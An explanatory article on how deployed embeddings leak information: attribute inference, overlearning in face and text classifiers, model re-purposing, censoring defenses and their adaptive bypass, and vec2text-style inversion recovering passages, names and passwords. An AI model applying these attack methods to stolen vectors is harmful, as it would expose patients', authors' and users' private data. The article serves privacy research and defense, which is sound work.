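# What Deployed Embeddings Reveal Beyond Their Task

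## Embeddings and what it means for one to leak

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a machine-learning model called an encoder computes from an input such as a text, a photograph or a medical record. Other software uses the vector in place of the input. Encoders give similar inputs nearby vectors, so a program can compare two contracts, faces or X-rays by measuring the distance between their vectors. Search, recommendation and face recognition all depend on such comparisons. Researchers have repeatedly recovered sentences, faces, medical traits and identities from embeddings, yet companies keep embeddings in databases, pass them between services and sometimes give them away, often assuming that a vector holds little more than the gist of its input. The research raises the questions of how much an embedding reveals beyond its intended use, and whether an encoder could learn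 to keep only what that use requires.

Document search is the most ordinary use. Suppose a law firm that wants to search its own files cuts them into passages and runs each one through an encoder, which returns a vector of fixed length. The three encoders that Elaasar and Lopes tested in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) return between 768 and 1,536 numbers per text. When a lawyer types a question, the same encoder turns it into a vector, and the database searches for stored vectors that point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. A question about getting out of a lease early can then match a passage on the termination of tenancies, even though the two share hardly any words. In retrieval-augmented generation, a common design for company chatbots,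 software then pastes the retrieved passages into a language model's prompt.

Encoders learn this notion of closeness in training. In one common recipe, which Song and Raghunathan describe in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (2020), the encoder Φ receives a sentence a, a sentence b that really stood next to it, and a batch of random sentences. Training then raises the probability

P(b | a) = exp(Φ(b)·Φ(a)) / Σ exp(Φ(x)·Φ(a)),

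where x in the sum runs over b and the random sentences, and the dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Anything that helps to tell the true neighbor from the others raises this number. Topic helps. So may a surname, or a habit of punctuation that two sentences by the same author share. The formula contains no penalty for keeping such things.

A vector is also large enough to hold its text, so its size alone does not protect the text from leaking. At 32 bits per number, 768 numbers take up 24,576 bits. A passage of 32 tokens (the word pieces that language models read), drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000, needs at most about 480 bits. An encoder may well leave most of the vector's capacity unused.

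### How vectors reach someone else

Vectors leave their owner's hands by deliberate release, through outsourced storage and in breaches.

People who release embeddings deliberately often do so to protect privacy. A hospital that is not allowed to share scans can share embeddings of them instead. In model partitioning, a phone runs the first layers of a model and sends only the resulting vector to a server, which finishes the computation. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) describes proponents' argument that the service provider has nothing to misuse because people share only a representation of their data. Here the possible attacker is the recipient, who holds the vectors lawfully and for an agreed purpose.

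Outsourced storage relies on similar reasoning. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, describe hosted vector databases that receive embeddings from the data owner but never the text. The server answers a search with the index number of the matching document, and the owner looks up the document locally. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that some organizations may store only embeddings to comply with data-minimization policies, and so unknowingly keep recoverable text.

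A breach at a company that hosts vectors can expose them without anyone's consent. Qdrant is a German company whose open-source vector database many AI applications use for search. On 3 December 2026, its security staff noticed suspicious activity in Qdrant Cloud, the hosted version, and found that intruders had had access since late November. *Qdrant взломана. Хакеры захватили административный доступ к облаку* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, summarizes the company's notice to customers. The intruders used stolen credentials that Qdrant had created to automate its internal operations. These gave them administrative rights over part of the cloud's control systems, where they obtained further credentials for the systems that run customers' clusters (a cluster is the group of servers that holds a customer's database). Qdrant cannot rule out that they copied customers' names and email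 addresses, because it did not log that kind of access.

As of Antipov's report on 6 December, the investigation had not established that any data was stolen from the clusters, and the number of affected organizations was unknown. Qdrant's *Security maintenance* (2026), a status-page notice from the same day, announced that the company was urgently replacing the machines its clusters run on in one Microsoft Azure region. Qdrant posted a similar notice for a second region about an hour later. Neither notice mentions the intrusion, so a connection is plausible but unconfirmed.

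If the intruders had read a cluster, they might not have needed to attack the embeddings at all, because the original text may have been stored with them. According to Qdrant's documentation page *Payload*, customers can store beside each vector any information that fits into JSON, a common format for structured data. Popular toolkits for building on language models include a field for the passage itself, which is named "text" by default in LlamaIndex's Qdrant connector and "page_content" in an older LangChain connector. A search tool has to show the user something, and the simplest place to keep the passage is next to its vector, but a thief who copies such a database can read the text directly. Attacks on the vectors themselves matter for owners who left the text out and may therefore believe they have little to lose.

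### What an attacker may want

An attacker who has only a vector from the law firm's index might settle for one fact about the passage, such as who wrote it or whether it concerns a divorce. Predicting such a property from an embedding is called attribute inference. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) gives the standard procedure. The attacker collects inputs for which they already know the property, runs them through the encoder, trains an ordinary classifier to predict the property from the resulting vectors, and applies that classifier to the stolen vector. The collected inputs need not come from the same dataset as the target. Song and Raghunathan used this approach to tell hundreds of authors apart, with 10 to 50 labeled sentences per author. Embeddings from encoders trained on neighboring sentences worked 1.5 to 3 times as well as earlier methods of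 style analysis and embeddings from other kinds of training.

Embedding inversion tries to reconstruct the input itself, such as the wording of a passage or a picture of a face. The best-known method for text is vec2text, with which Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word in their most favorable setting. A perfect inversion reveals every attribute that a reader could find in the input. But attributes can leak even when inversion fails, so a defense that garbles reconstructions may leave a diagnosis or the author's identity as easy to predict as before.

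An attacker can also do harm without learning what any vector encodes, by recognizing that two embeddings come from the same person or document. This is called linkage. If a clinic publishes vectors under random patient numbers, an insurer that holds another vector computed from the same patient by the same encoder may be able to identify the patient by how close the two vectors are. With text, someone who suspects that the law firm holds a particular memo can embed the memo and look for the result in the index. Morris and colleagues treat a cosine similarity of exactly 1 as proof that a guessed text is the original, because different texts so rarely share a vector.

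Reusing an encoder for another purpose is a different kind of threat, because the victim's stored vectors play no part in it. Song and Shmatikov call it re-purposing. They take a model trained for a harmless task, attach a new classifier to one of its layers, and continue training on a small labeled dataset that would be too small to produce an accurate model by itself. What the encoder learned for the first task does most of the work for the second. The exposure here comes from releasing the model, so encrypting a vector database does nothing about it. (Song and Raghunathan also study membership inference, in which the attacker asks whether some text was part of the encoder's training data. That concerns the encoder's past more than the input behind a given vector.)

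### What an attacker may have

Whether an embedding is safe depends on what the attacker starts with. At minimum, the attacker has the vectors. With those alone, an attacker can measure distances, find clusters of similar items and attempt linkage, but cannot directly tell what a given direction in the space means.

With query access, an attacker can submit inputs of their choice to the encoder and read the vectors it returns, as any paying customer of a commercial embedding service can. Security researchers call this black-box access. White-box access adds the encoder's architecture and parameters, which anyone can download if the model is open. Elaasar and Lopes assume black-box access. Their attacker knows which encoder produced the stolen vector and can query it, but cannot see its architecture or parameters and does not interfere with the victim's system. They argue that this fits current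 practice because vectors are stored in databases and caches and sent between services, where an attacker could obtain them without breaking into the encoder.

An attacker who can query the encoder can also cheaply collect input-vector pairs for training an inverter. Morris and colleagues estimated that embedding five million 70-token documents cost $35 at 2023 rates. An attacker without query access might still find pairs elsewhere, for instance in a part of the same database that stores the text alongside the vectors.

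Labels are usually harder to get than raw text, which is easy to find online. Somebody has to find out which texts come from depressed patients or which faces belong to smokers. Song and Raghunathan argue that an attacker with plenty of labeled data is simply doing supervised learning and hardly counts as an attacker. They worry more about attacks that need only a few dozen labels because the encoder has already extracted the relevant information, so they used only 10 to 50 labeled examples per class.

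### Sufficient and minimal embeddings

An obvious remedy is to train the encoder to keep only what the task needs. Defining this precisely requires four quantities: the input X, the correct answer Y to the intended task, the embedding Z that the encoder computes from X, and some attribute S that the task does not involve predicting.

Mutual information measures how much one quantity tells about another. For X and Y it is

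I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

summed over all pairs of values. The result, in bits, is the average amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X, and equally the other way round. It is zero when the two are independent. Since the encoder sees only X, the embedding can never hold more information about the task answer than the input does, so I(Z;Y) is at most I(X;Y).

An embedding that reaches this ceiling, with I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), is a sufficient representation, meaning it keeps all the information relevant to the task. An encoder that copies its input unchanged is also sufficient. *Minimal* sufficiency rules out such a copy by requiring the smallest I(X;Z) among all sufficient representations. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, gives an equivalent test: a sufficient representation is minimal if it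 can be computed from every other sufficient representation. The minimal representation groups together all inputs that don't need to be distinguished for the task.

An embedding can perform well without being minimal. Appending anything else computed from the input, such as a patient's age, to a minimal representation leaves the best possible predictions exactly as good as before. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026) makes this point formally. An operator who monitors only the accuracy of a search engine or classifier will therefore never notice the extra information, and ordinary training, which also optimizes for accuracy, provides no particular incentive to remove it.

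Even a perfect encoder gives something away, because the answer itself does. If a hospital's system flags prostate cancer, every positive flag reveals the patient's sex, and no redesign of the embedding can prevent it. Stadler and colleagues call this fundamental leakage: whatever the correct task answer Y already reveals about S. They measure it by how often the best possible attacker guesses S correctly from Y. Beyond-task leakage is what the embedding adds, and they express it as a ratio of success rates on a logarithmic scale,

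log₂ ( Pr[correct guess of S from Z and Y] / Pr[correct guess of S from Y] ).

A value of zero means that the embedding does not help someone who already knows the task answer guess S. Measuring leakage against the best possible attacker is a deliberately strict standard. An actual attack gives only a lower bound on the leakage, and a failed attack may just have been a poor one.

### Two bits

A small example shows how these definitions can give different results. Let the input X consist of two bits, A and B. Each is 1 half the time, and they agree 80% of the time. The task answer Y equals A 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of B. For instance, A could be whether a scan shows a shadow, Y a radiologist's imperfect label for that shadow, and B whether the patient smokes. The intended task is to predict Y, while the attacker wants to learn B.

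With no information, the attacker guesses B correctly half the time. If the attacker learns Y and guesses that B has the same value, the guess is right when Y and B both match A (0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of cases) or both differ from A (0.1 × 0.2 = 2%). The total of 74% is the fundamental leakage.

The minimal sufficient embedding is Z = A. It is sufficient because B adds no information about Y once A is known. It is minimal because the two values of A lead to different predictions, so merging them would lose information about Y. An attacker who sees A guesses B correctly 80% of the time. An embedding that keeps both bits is also sufficient, but it reveals B completely.

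| What the attacker sees | Correct guesses of B | Information about the input |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0 bits |
| The task answer, Y | 74% | 0.53 bits |
| The minimal sufficient embedding, Z = A | 80% | 1.00 bit |
| An embedding that keeps both bits | 100% | 1.72 bits |

Both embeddings predict Y correctly 90% of the time, so their task accuracy does not distinguish them. Going from the larger to the smaller reduces beyond-task leakage about B from 0.43 to 0.11 on the logarithmic scale. Some leakage remains, so a minimal embedding is not necessarily private. Of the remaining 30 percentage points above chance, 24 are fundamental and six come from the embedding.

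That six-point gap exists because the task answer is noisy. To predict a noisy label as well as possible, the encoder has to pass on A exactly, and A is a better clue to B than the label is. If Y always equaled A, the gap would vanish, but the attacker would then guess B correctly 80% of the time from the answer alone. With the noisy label, the encoder can close the gap by adding noise to what it sends. If it flips A at random one time in ten, the accuracy of guessing B from the embedding drops to 74%, but the accuracy of predicting Y also drops, from 90% to 82%. Stadler and colleagues have proved that a trade-off between usefulness and beyond-task leakage applies to every encoder when no input determines the task answer with certainty.

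## A gender classifier that also learned race and identity

A classifier that sorts faces into male and female has only two possible outputs, so its embedding could be tiny, but ordinary training produces one that holds more information than the task requires. When Song and Shmatikov trained such classifiers, an attacker could use the vectors just before the output to predict race far better than by guessing. In a third of cases, the attacker could also identify which of 500 people was in the picture. Song and Shmatikov called this overlearning, meaning that a model trained for a simple objective also learns to recognize sensitive attributes that the objective does not involve.

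Elazar and Goldberg (2018) had already found this effect in text. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, they trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets and recovered the writer's likely race from its vectors 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Song and Shmatikov named the problem and also showed it in images and medical records.

### Seven tasks and what leaked alongside them

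Song and Shmatikov used seven datasets labeled for both a task and a sensitive attribute. For each, they trained a classifier on the task and attacked the vectors in its last fully connected layer, where one would expect the most task-specific information. Their attack network had two hidden layers and was trained on a labeled set half the size of the classifier's training data, which is far more labels than Song and Raghunathan allowed their attacker. In the table, the blind guess is always the attribute's most common value.

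| Dataset | Intended task | Attribute attacked | Blind guess | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heritage Health, 55,000 patients | Whether a mortality index exceeds zero | Age, in nine bands | 16.0% | 32.5% |
| UTKFace, 23,000 faces | Gender | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| FaceScrub, 74,000 faces | Gender | Which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Places365, 73,000 scenes | Indoors or outdoors | Which of 365 scene types | 1.4% | 31.0% |
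| Twitter, 46,000 tweets | Author's age | Which of 151 authors | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| Yelp, 39,000 reviews | Review score | Which of 137 authors | 15.9% | 33.1% |
| PIPA, 60,000 photos | Identity of a head | Whether two heads come from one photo | 68.5% | 88.0% |

Training gender classifiers on faces of only one race did little to hide race in their vectors. The attacker could still use the vectors to identify which of four races a person belonged to with 61% to 62% accuracy, almost as high as after training on the full dataset.

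In FaceScrub a person's identity determines the gender label, and in Places365 the scene type determines whether the picture was taken indoors, so Song and Shmatikov go too far in describing the attributes as statistically uncorrelated with the tasks. Some of the leakage is therefore fundamental, but a task with two answers can at most double an attacker's chance of guessing right. Gender alone could raise the FaceScrub figure from 1.4% to no more than 2.8%, so nearly all of the 33.7% is beyond-task leakage.

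A more serious complication is that the networks for Places365 and PIPA started from layers already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labeled by object. The general features that revealed the scene type may have come from that earlier training. The gender classifiers are better evidence because they were small networks without this pretraining.

Others have since found the same kind of leakage. In *ML-Doctor* (2021), Liu, Wen and colleagues reversed the UTKFace experiment by training classifiers to predict race and inferring sex from the embeddings, with about 80% accuracy for one common network design. They found no clear relationship between this leakage and overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples, so a model that generalizes well can still leak these attributes. Adding noise during training and training a second model to imitate the first both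 reduce the risk of revealing who was in the training data, but neither stopped attribute inference. *Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks of Contrastive Learning* (2021) applies the same attack to encoders trained without task labels and attributes the attack's success against ordinary classifiers to overlearning.

Such attacks may work less well on text from other sources. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, a follow-up that Elazar co-wrote, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) trained attackers on tweets from PAN16, the collection that also supplied Song and Shmatikov's Twitter data. An attacker that guessed an author's age group correctly for 68% of held-out PAN16 tweets managed about 51% on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media, with chance at 50%. For gender, accuracy fell from 57% to 51% on tweets by 100 new authors. Song and Shmatikov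 trained and tested each attacker within a single dataset. This hardly matters for recognizing known authors, since the attacker needs samples of their writing anyway. But the figures for race and age may overstate how well an attacker would do with labeled examples from another source.

### Turning the classifier to another use

Song and Shmatikov also tested re-purposing, their attack on the model itself. They fine-tuned each trained network on a sample 2% to 10% the size of the original training set, and compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same sample. With 2% of the Twitter data, the re-purposed model was 13 percentage points more accurate at identifying authors. With 4% of FaceScrub, it was 15 points more accurate at identifying people. The advantage for race was smaller, between 0.3 and 4.7 points. Song and Shmatikov write that re-purposed models always did better,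 but in their Heritage Health results these models did slightly worse at three of the five sample sizes.

This makes it hard to regulate data by purpose. A company could collect faces for a permitted use, delete them on schedule, and still own a model that someone can easily convert into one that identifies people. Song and Shmatikov conclude that regulators should focus on how people apply models, because it may be impossible to list what a model has learned.

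*Self-Destructing Models* (2022) describes a way to train a model so that the conversion itself fails. An inner loop repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task, as a thief would. An outer loop adjusts the model's starting parameters to make this fine-tuning work as badly as possible. The developer must know the harmful task in advance and have data for it.

### Training an encoder to hide an attribute

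Censoring is the more general defense. Edwards and Storkey (2015) proposed the adversarial version in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*. During training, two networks take each embedding as input. One predicts the task answer, and the other, the adversary, predicts the sensitive attribute. The encoder learns to produce embeddings from which the first network can predict accurately but the adversary can't.

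Gradient reversal is a convenient way to do this in a single pass. Neural networks learn from gradients, signals that flow backward from the output and indicate how to change each parameter to reduce the error. Elazar and Goldberg place an extra layer between the encoder and the adversary. On the way forward it passes the embedding along unchanged. On the way back it multiplies the adversary's gradient by −γ, where γ sets the strength of the censoring. The adversary therefore keeps improving at its job, while the encoder receives the opposite instruction and changes so as to make the adversary's error larger. In effect, the encoder minimizes

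(error on the task) − γ × (adversary's error on the attribute).

An information penalty dispenses with the adversary. Here the encoder maximizes

I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X) − λ I(Z;S),

which rewards information about the task answer, charges for information about the input in general, and charges extra for information about the attribute. Since nobody can compute these quantities exactly for images, training optimizes an approximation. Part of it is a decoder that tries to rebuild the input from the embedding and the attribute together. Because the decoder gets the attribute for free, the embedding has no need to carry it.

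Song and Shmatikov tried both methods, though they did not apply the information penalty to text. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Attribute, uncensored | Attribute, adversary | Attribute, penalty | Task, uncensored | Task, adversary | Task, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heritage Health | 32.5 | 32.0 | 26.6 | 84.3 | 80.2 | 82.6 |
| UTKFace | 62.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 90.4 | 90.2 | 88.2 |
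| FaceScrub | 33.7 | 30.2 | 10.6 | 98.8 | 97.9 | 97.7 |
| Places365 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 2.3 | 91.4 | 90.8 | 89.8 |
| Twitter | 38.5 | 34.3 | – | 76.2 | 58.0 | – |
| Yelp | 33.1 | 27.3 | – | 57.8 | 56.8 | – |
| PIPA | 88.0 | 70.0 | 82.0 | 77.3 | 52.0 | 29.6 |

Adversarial training cut the excess leakage about race by about half with almost no loss of task accuracy, but barely reduced leakage about identity. On Twitter, it lowered task accuracy by 18 points and the attacker's accuracy by only four. Increasing γ did not help, and on UTKFace and Yelp it even made the attack more accurate. The information penalty worked much better on FaceScrub and Places365, but on PIPA it ruined the classifier and left most of the leakage in place.

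An adaptive attacker can also recover some of the information that censoring hides. Song and Shmatikov's attacker first trains a separate model, with an uncensored encoder, to predict the attribute from raw inputs. The attacker then runs labeled inputs through both encoders, trains a small network to translate each censored vector into its uncensored counterpart, and predicts the attribute from the translated vectors. Against adversarial censoring, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.4% on race, from 12.6% to 19.7% on scene type, and from 30.2% to 40.4% on identity. The identity result is higher than the plain attack achieved on *uncensored* vectors, so the plain attack probably missed much of the identity information in them. The information penalty resisted the adaptive attack better, with accuracy rising to 16.4% on identity and only 3.1% on scene type.

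The adversary's failure during training is thus poor evidence that the attribute is gone. Elazar and Goldberg had also found this. When their adversary's accuracy on race had fallen to 49.0%, no better than chance, a new attacker with the same architecture and data reached 56.0%. The attacker has the advantage of training on a finished encoder, while the adversary must train on one that keeps changing.

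*10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical reason to expect censored embeddings to retain information about the attribute. If a network involves no randomness and each layer maps different inputs to different outputs, the embedding Z contains everything the input X revealed about the attribute S, so I(Z;S) = I(X;S). Censoring can make the attribute harder to read from such an embedding but cannot remove it. The theorem assumes unlimited numerical precision and activation functions such as the sigmoid, which never give two inputs the same output. It does not cover encoders that add noise, round their outputs heavily, or use ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. Song and Shmatikov's information penalty uses a random encoder, which may help explain why it did better on faces and scenes.

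### Whether overlearning is unavoidable

To explain this, Song and Shmatikov compared networks trained on the intended task with networks trained to predict the sensitive attribute, measuring how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs. The lower layers were very similar from early in training, and on FaceScrub even the higher layers were similar. Presumably both tasks require detecting edges, textures and shapes, which can help a network recognize many other things. The researchers also conjecture that varied data leads a network to learn more general features. In support, they found that a gender classifier trained on pictures of 500 people moved further from its random starting point than one trained on the same number of pictures of 50 people.

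Some of this information may not be learned. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made artificial images in which shape, texture and color varied independently. They could read all three features from the upper layers of untrained networks. Training a network on one feature made that feature easier to read and partly suppressed the others, though they could still be read better than chance. So an attack that beats guessing does not show that training created the leak, and a comparison with an untrained encoder would have helped. The re-purposing results are better evidence of learning, because starting from the trained layers worked better than starting from scratch. Heritage Health shows no such advantage, so the age information that leaked there may have just passed through from the input.

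Song and Shmatikov infer from the failure of censoring and the similarity between layers that overlearning may be intrinsic to some tasks. They suggest that there may be no set of features that reveals a face's gender but not its race or identity. Taken literally, this is wrong for the embedding that leaves the device, because that embedding could be just the classifier's yes-or-no answer. This answer is exactly as accurate as the classifier and can at most double an attacker's chance of naming the person. But it may be unavoidable that the network computes richer features on the way to that answer. This matters if someone intercepts an early layer or obtains the model, or if the embedding must also support later tasks that need more than a single bit.

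The paper's own results also weaken the claim. On Places365, the information penalty cut the attack's accuracy to 2.3%, no more than the correct indoor-or-outdoor answer could give away by itself, and task accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. Censoring could also prevent useful re-purposing. Censoring only the last layer of the FaceScrub classifier left a thief's advantage intact, but moderate censoring of either of the first two layers made the re-purposed model worse than one trained from scratch in eight of ten cases. This lowered gender accuracy by 1.7 or 2.9 points, depending on the layer. The censoring strength has to be chosen carefully, since doubling it on the first layer reduced the gender classifier to guessing.

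A recent retest on chest X-rays suggests that much of the failure came from the censoring method. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) measured how well an attacker's network could read sex from the embeddings of two disease classifiers. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman, so 0.5 is chance. Without censoring, the AUROC was 0.98. Gradient reversal left it at about 0.95, even though the researchers tried eight strengths. They also trained normalizing flows, which are reversible networks, to give both sexes' embeddings the same distribution. This reduced the AUROC for sex to between 0.60 and 0.64, so sex was still detectable, and lowered the AUROC for diagnosis by at most 0.01. Stadler and colleagues, who also tested censoring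 on face attributes, argue that some trade-off between censoring and task performance is unavoidable.

Parikh and colleagues also show that much of the drop in task performance from censoring can come from trying to hide fundamental leakage, which is what the task answer itself reveals about group membership. They took a Dutch census dataset and widened the difference between two groups' outcomes. Hiding group membership entirely then cut task AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71. Hiding it only among people with the same task answer, which leaves fundamental leakage in place, cut it to 0.89.

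All these methods need someone to name the attribute and supply labels for it. This is a problem for Song and Shmatikov's single-race classifiers, because an adversary can't learn to predict race from a training set in which everyone has the same race. *Reducing Overlearning through Disentangled Representations by Suppressing Unknown Tasks* (2020) proposes attaching several gradient-reversal branches with random labels, in the hope of suppressing any classification other than the intended one. But an encoder that has learned to hide arbitrary groupings of its inputs won't necessarily hide a grouping as regular as race.

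## Recovering text with an inverter trained on the same encoder

In embedding inversion, an attacker runs ordinary texts through the encoder that produced the stolen vectors and trains a second model, the inverter, to recover each text from its vector. Unlike attribute inference and censoring, this doesn't require choosing an attribute and finding labeled examples of it. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers went from recovering an unordered set of words this way to reproducing most short passages exactly.

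### From loose words to sentences

Inverting a vector by embedding every possible text until one matches is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴⁴ texts of 32 tokens. Song and Raghunathan tried something easier, recovering the words of a sentence without their order. They trained a small network on 200,000 sentences from books, each paired with its vector. The network predicts one word at a time from the vector and the words it has already predicted. They measured its accuracy by F1, which combines the share of predicted words that are correct with the share of the sentence's words that are recovered. On new sentences from the same collection, F1 ranged from 55% to 74% across four encoders. Training on Wikipedia sentences instead lowered F1 by only two to five points, so the attacker does not need texts that closely resemble the victim's.

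Song and Raghunathan also tried attacks that use the encoder's parameters. The first gradually adjusts a blend of candidate words until its embedding matches the target. It reached an F1 of 57% on a small recurrent encoder but less than 1% on BERT, a 12-layer language model. The second estimates the average of the input's word vectors, then looks for a few words that would produce that average, which raised the F1 on BERT to 50%. The network that needed only query access still did better on three of the four encoders, so keeping an encoder's parameters secret gives little protection.

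The same set of words can form sentences with different meanings. Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, point out that "Alice likes Bob" and "Bob likes Alice" contain the same words. A more serious weakness is that when they repeated the earlier attacks on five newer encoders, the attacks recovered mostly words like "the" and "to" and found less than 3% of named entities, such as people and places.

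GEIA reconstructs sentences from stolen embeddings using GPT-2, a language model that writes text one token at a time. The embedding takes the place of the first token, and the model learns to continue with the original sentence. GEIA recovered about 40% of named entities in chat messages and about 15% in sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia. Specialized details were hard to recover. For a question about the population of Fresno, most reconstructions asked about a city's population in 2010, but seven out of ten did not name Fresno.

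### Guessing, embedding and correcting

GEIA writes its text once and never checks whether the result has the right embedding. Vec2text adds this check. Morris and colleagues define inversion as a search for the text whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as the stolen one:

x̂ = argmax over x of cos(φ(x), e),

where e is the stolen vector, φ is the encoder and x is any possible text.

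The first model, a version of T5, produces the initial guess. T5 is a language model that turns one sequence into another, so a small network first expands the stolen vector into a sequence of 16 vectors that T5 can process as if they were tokens. The researchers trained this model on pairs of texts and embeddings to give the true text as high a probability as possible.

The attacker then embeds the guess with the victim's encoder to get a second vector, ê. A second T5 model, the corrector, receives the target vector e, the guess's vector ê, their difference e − ê and the text of the guess. The difference gives the direction of the guess's error. The corrector writes a new text, the attacker embeds it, and the loop repeats. The corrector is trained only to get from a first guess to the true text in a single step, but it also works when applied repeatedly to its own output.

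With beam search, the attacker keeps several candidates, say eight, rather than committing too early to one. In each round, the corrector proposes eight revisions of each candidate, and the attacker embeds all 64 and keeps the eight whose embeddings are closest to the target.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the process with a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess has the right name and country, but describes him only as an artist and gives his birth as 11 August 1974 in Erlangen. Its cosine similarity to the target is 0.85. The second guess includes "painter and glass artist" and the correct year, and similarity rises to 0.99. The third has every fact right and lacks only a comma. The fourth adds the comma and reaches 1.00.

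Exact recovery depends heavily on feedback from the encoder. A corrector trained without the embedding of its current guess reproduced 4.2% of passages exactly after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0% for one trained with it (neither used beam search). The first guess matters much less. Starting from random tokens gave 50.0% after 20 rounds, and starting from the first model's guess gave 51.6%.

This feedback requires many queries. The widest search that Morris and colleagues tried, with eight candidates and 50 rounds, embeds up to 3,200 texts to invert a single vector. At the 2023 price of $0.0001 per 1,000 tokens, that costs about one cent for a 32-token passage. This would hardly deter someone looking for particular documents, but inverting a million vectors would cost about $10,000.

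In their experiments, Morris and colleagues found no evidence that wrong texts with the right vector were a problem for the search. Li and colleagues argue that a perfect inverter is impossible because encoders usually merge the vectors of individual tokens into one, for instance by averaging, so different texts can end up with the same embedding. But with vectors of 768 numbers, texts would have to be longer than roughly 1,640 tokens before there were more possible texts than vectors and some had to share one.

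### What vec2text recovered in 2023

Morris and colleagues attacked two encoders: GTR-base, an open model for document search, and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which they could only query. For each encoder, they tested the inverter on new passages from the collection it had trained on. The table gives the percentage of passages recovered word for word and, in the last column, token F1, the overlap between the tokens of the original and recovered texts, regardless of order.

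| Encoder and texts | Average tokens | Exact, first guess | Exact, 50 rounds | Exact, 50 rounds with beam search | Token F1, with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, Wikipedia | 32 | 0.0 | 40.6 | 92.0 | 99 |
| ada-002, web passages | 32 | 0.0 | 14.8 | 60.9 | 96 |
| ada-002, web passages | 81 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 84 |

The 92% figure, which later papers quote most often, depends on an open encoder, passages of exactly the length used in training, and an extensive search. Song and Raghunathan's method and a GPT-2 decoder like the one in GEIA recovered none of the same Wikipedia passages exactly.

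Clinical notes were a harder and more realistic test, because the inverter for GTR-base was trained on Wikipedia. The notes came from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records with patients' names removed. Morris and colleagues took a version with fake names inserted by other researchers, cut each note to 32 tokens, and kept only notes that contained a name. Vec2text recovered 89% of full names, compared with 11% in its first guess, but reproduced only 26% of the notes exactly. General words such as "arrived" and "transferred" were easiest to recover, and specific medical terms such as "hypoxic" were hardest.

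### Repeating the attack, and trying it on passwords

Seputis, Li, Langerak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran the attack with the inverters that Morris and colleagues had released. They recovered 94.0% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages and 8.1% of the 81-token web passages, which confirms both ends of the original range.

Morris and colleagues never released the inverter they had trained on 32-token texts for ada-002, so Seputis and colleagues could not check the 60.9% figure. They used the 128-token version instead, and it recovered just 4.8% of the 32-token texts. They conclude that an inverter works best on texts about as long as those it was trained on. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the same inverter scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share, when tested on questions from the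 website Quora that average only 16 tokens. The Quora questions are complete, whereas the 32-token texts were longer passages cut short, and their abrupt endings may be why the inverter did badly on them.

Results on unfamiliar kinds of text were less stable. Seputis and colleagues came close to the original scores on Quora and on web passages, but on a set of biomedical abstracts they got a BLEU score of 8.6, compared with the 22.8 reported by Morris and colleagues. They suspect that Morris and colleagues used other versions of the inverter for some tests, and note that some of the original tests used as few as 90 texts. They confirmed that adding noise to the vectors weakens vec2text, although *Denoising-Aware Inversion* describes an inverter built for noisy vectors.

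Passwords test whether an inverter can recover text that often has no meaning for an encoder to capture. Seputis and colleagues took 1,000 passwords at each of three strengths from a 2015 leak at the web host 000Webhost and embedded each one by itself. The inverter for ada-002, trained on ordinary web passages, recovered 36% of the easy passwords (such as "mafia4"), 22% of the medium ones (such as "tribon1399") and 4% of the hard ones. The inverter for GTR-base recovered none, and the researchers don't know why.

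These figures do not measure how often vec2text would recover a password from the middle of an email, where the vector must also encode the surrounding words. An attacker may not need an inverter for weak passwords embedded on their own, because anyone who can query the encoder can embed a public list of leaked passwords and look for matching vectors.

### Newer commercial encoders

Elaasar and Lopes tried vec2text on two newer commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. They trained an inverter and a corrector for each encoder on about 8.8 million web passages of up to 128 tokens. They tested 800 texts in each of five categories, all between 60 and 80 characters long to keep length from distorting the comparison.

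The general instructions are requests that people might type into a chatbot. A language model reworded each one to produce the paraphrased instructions. The health-related prompts come from the same collection as the general instructions and were selected by keywords such as "symptom" and "surgery". The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces.

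| Texts | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
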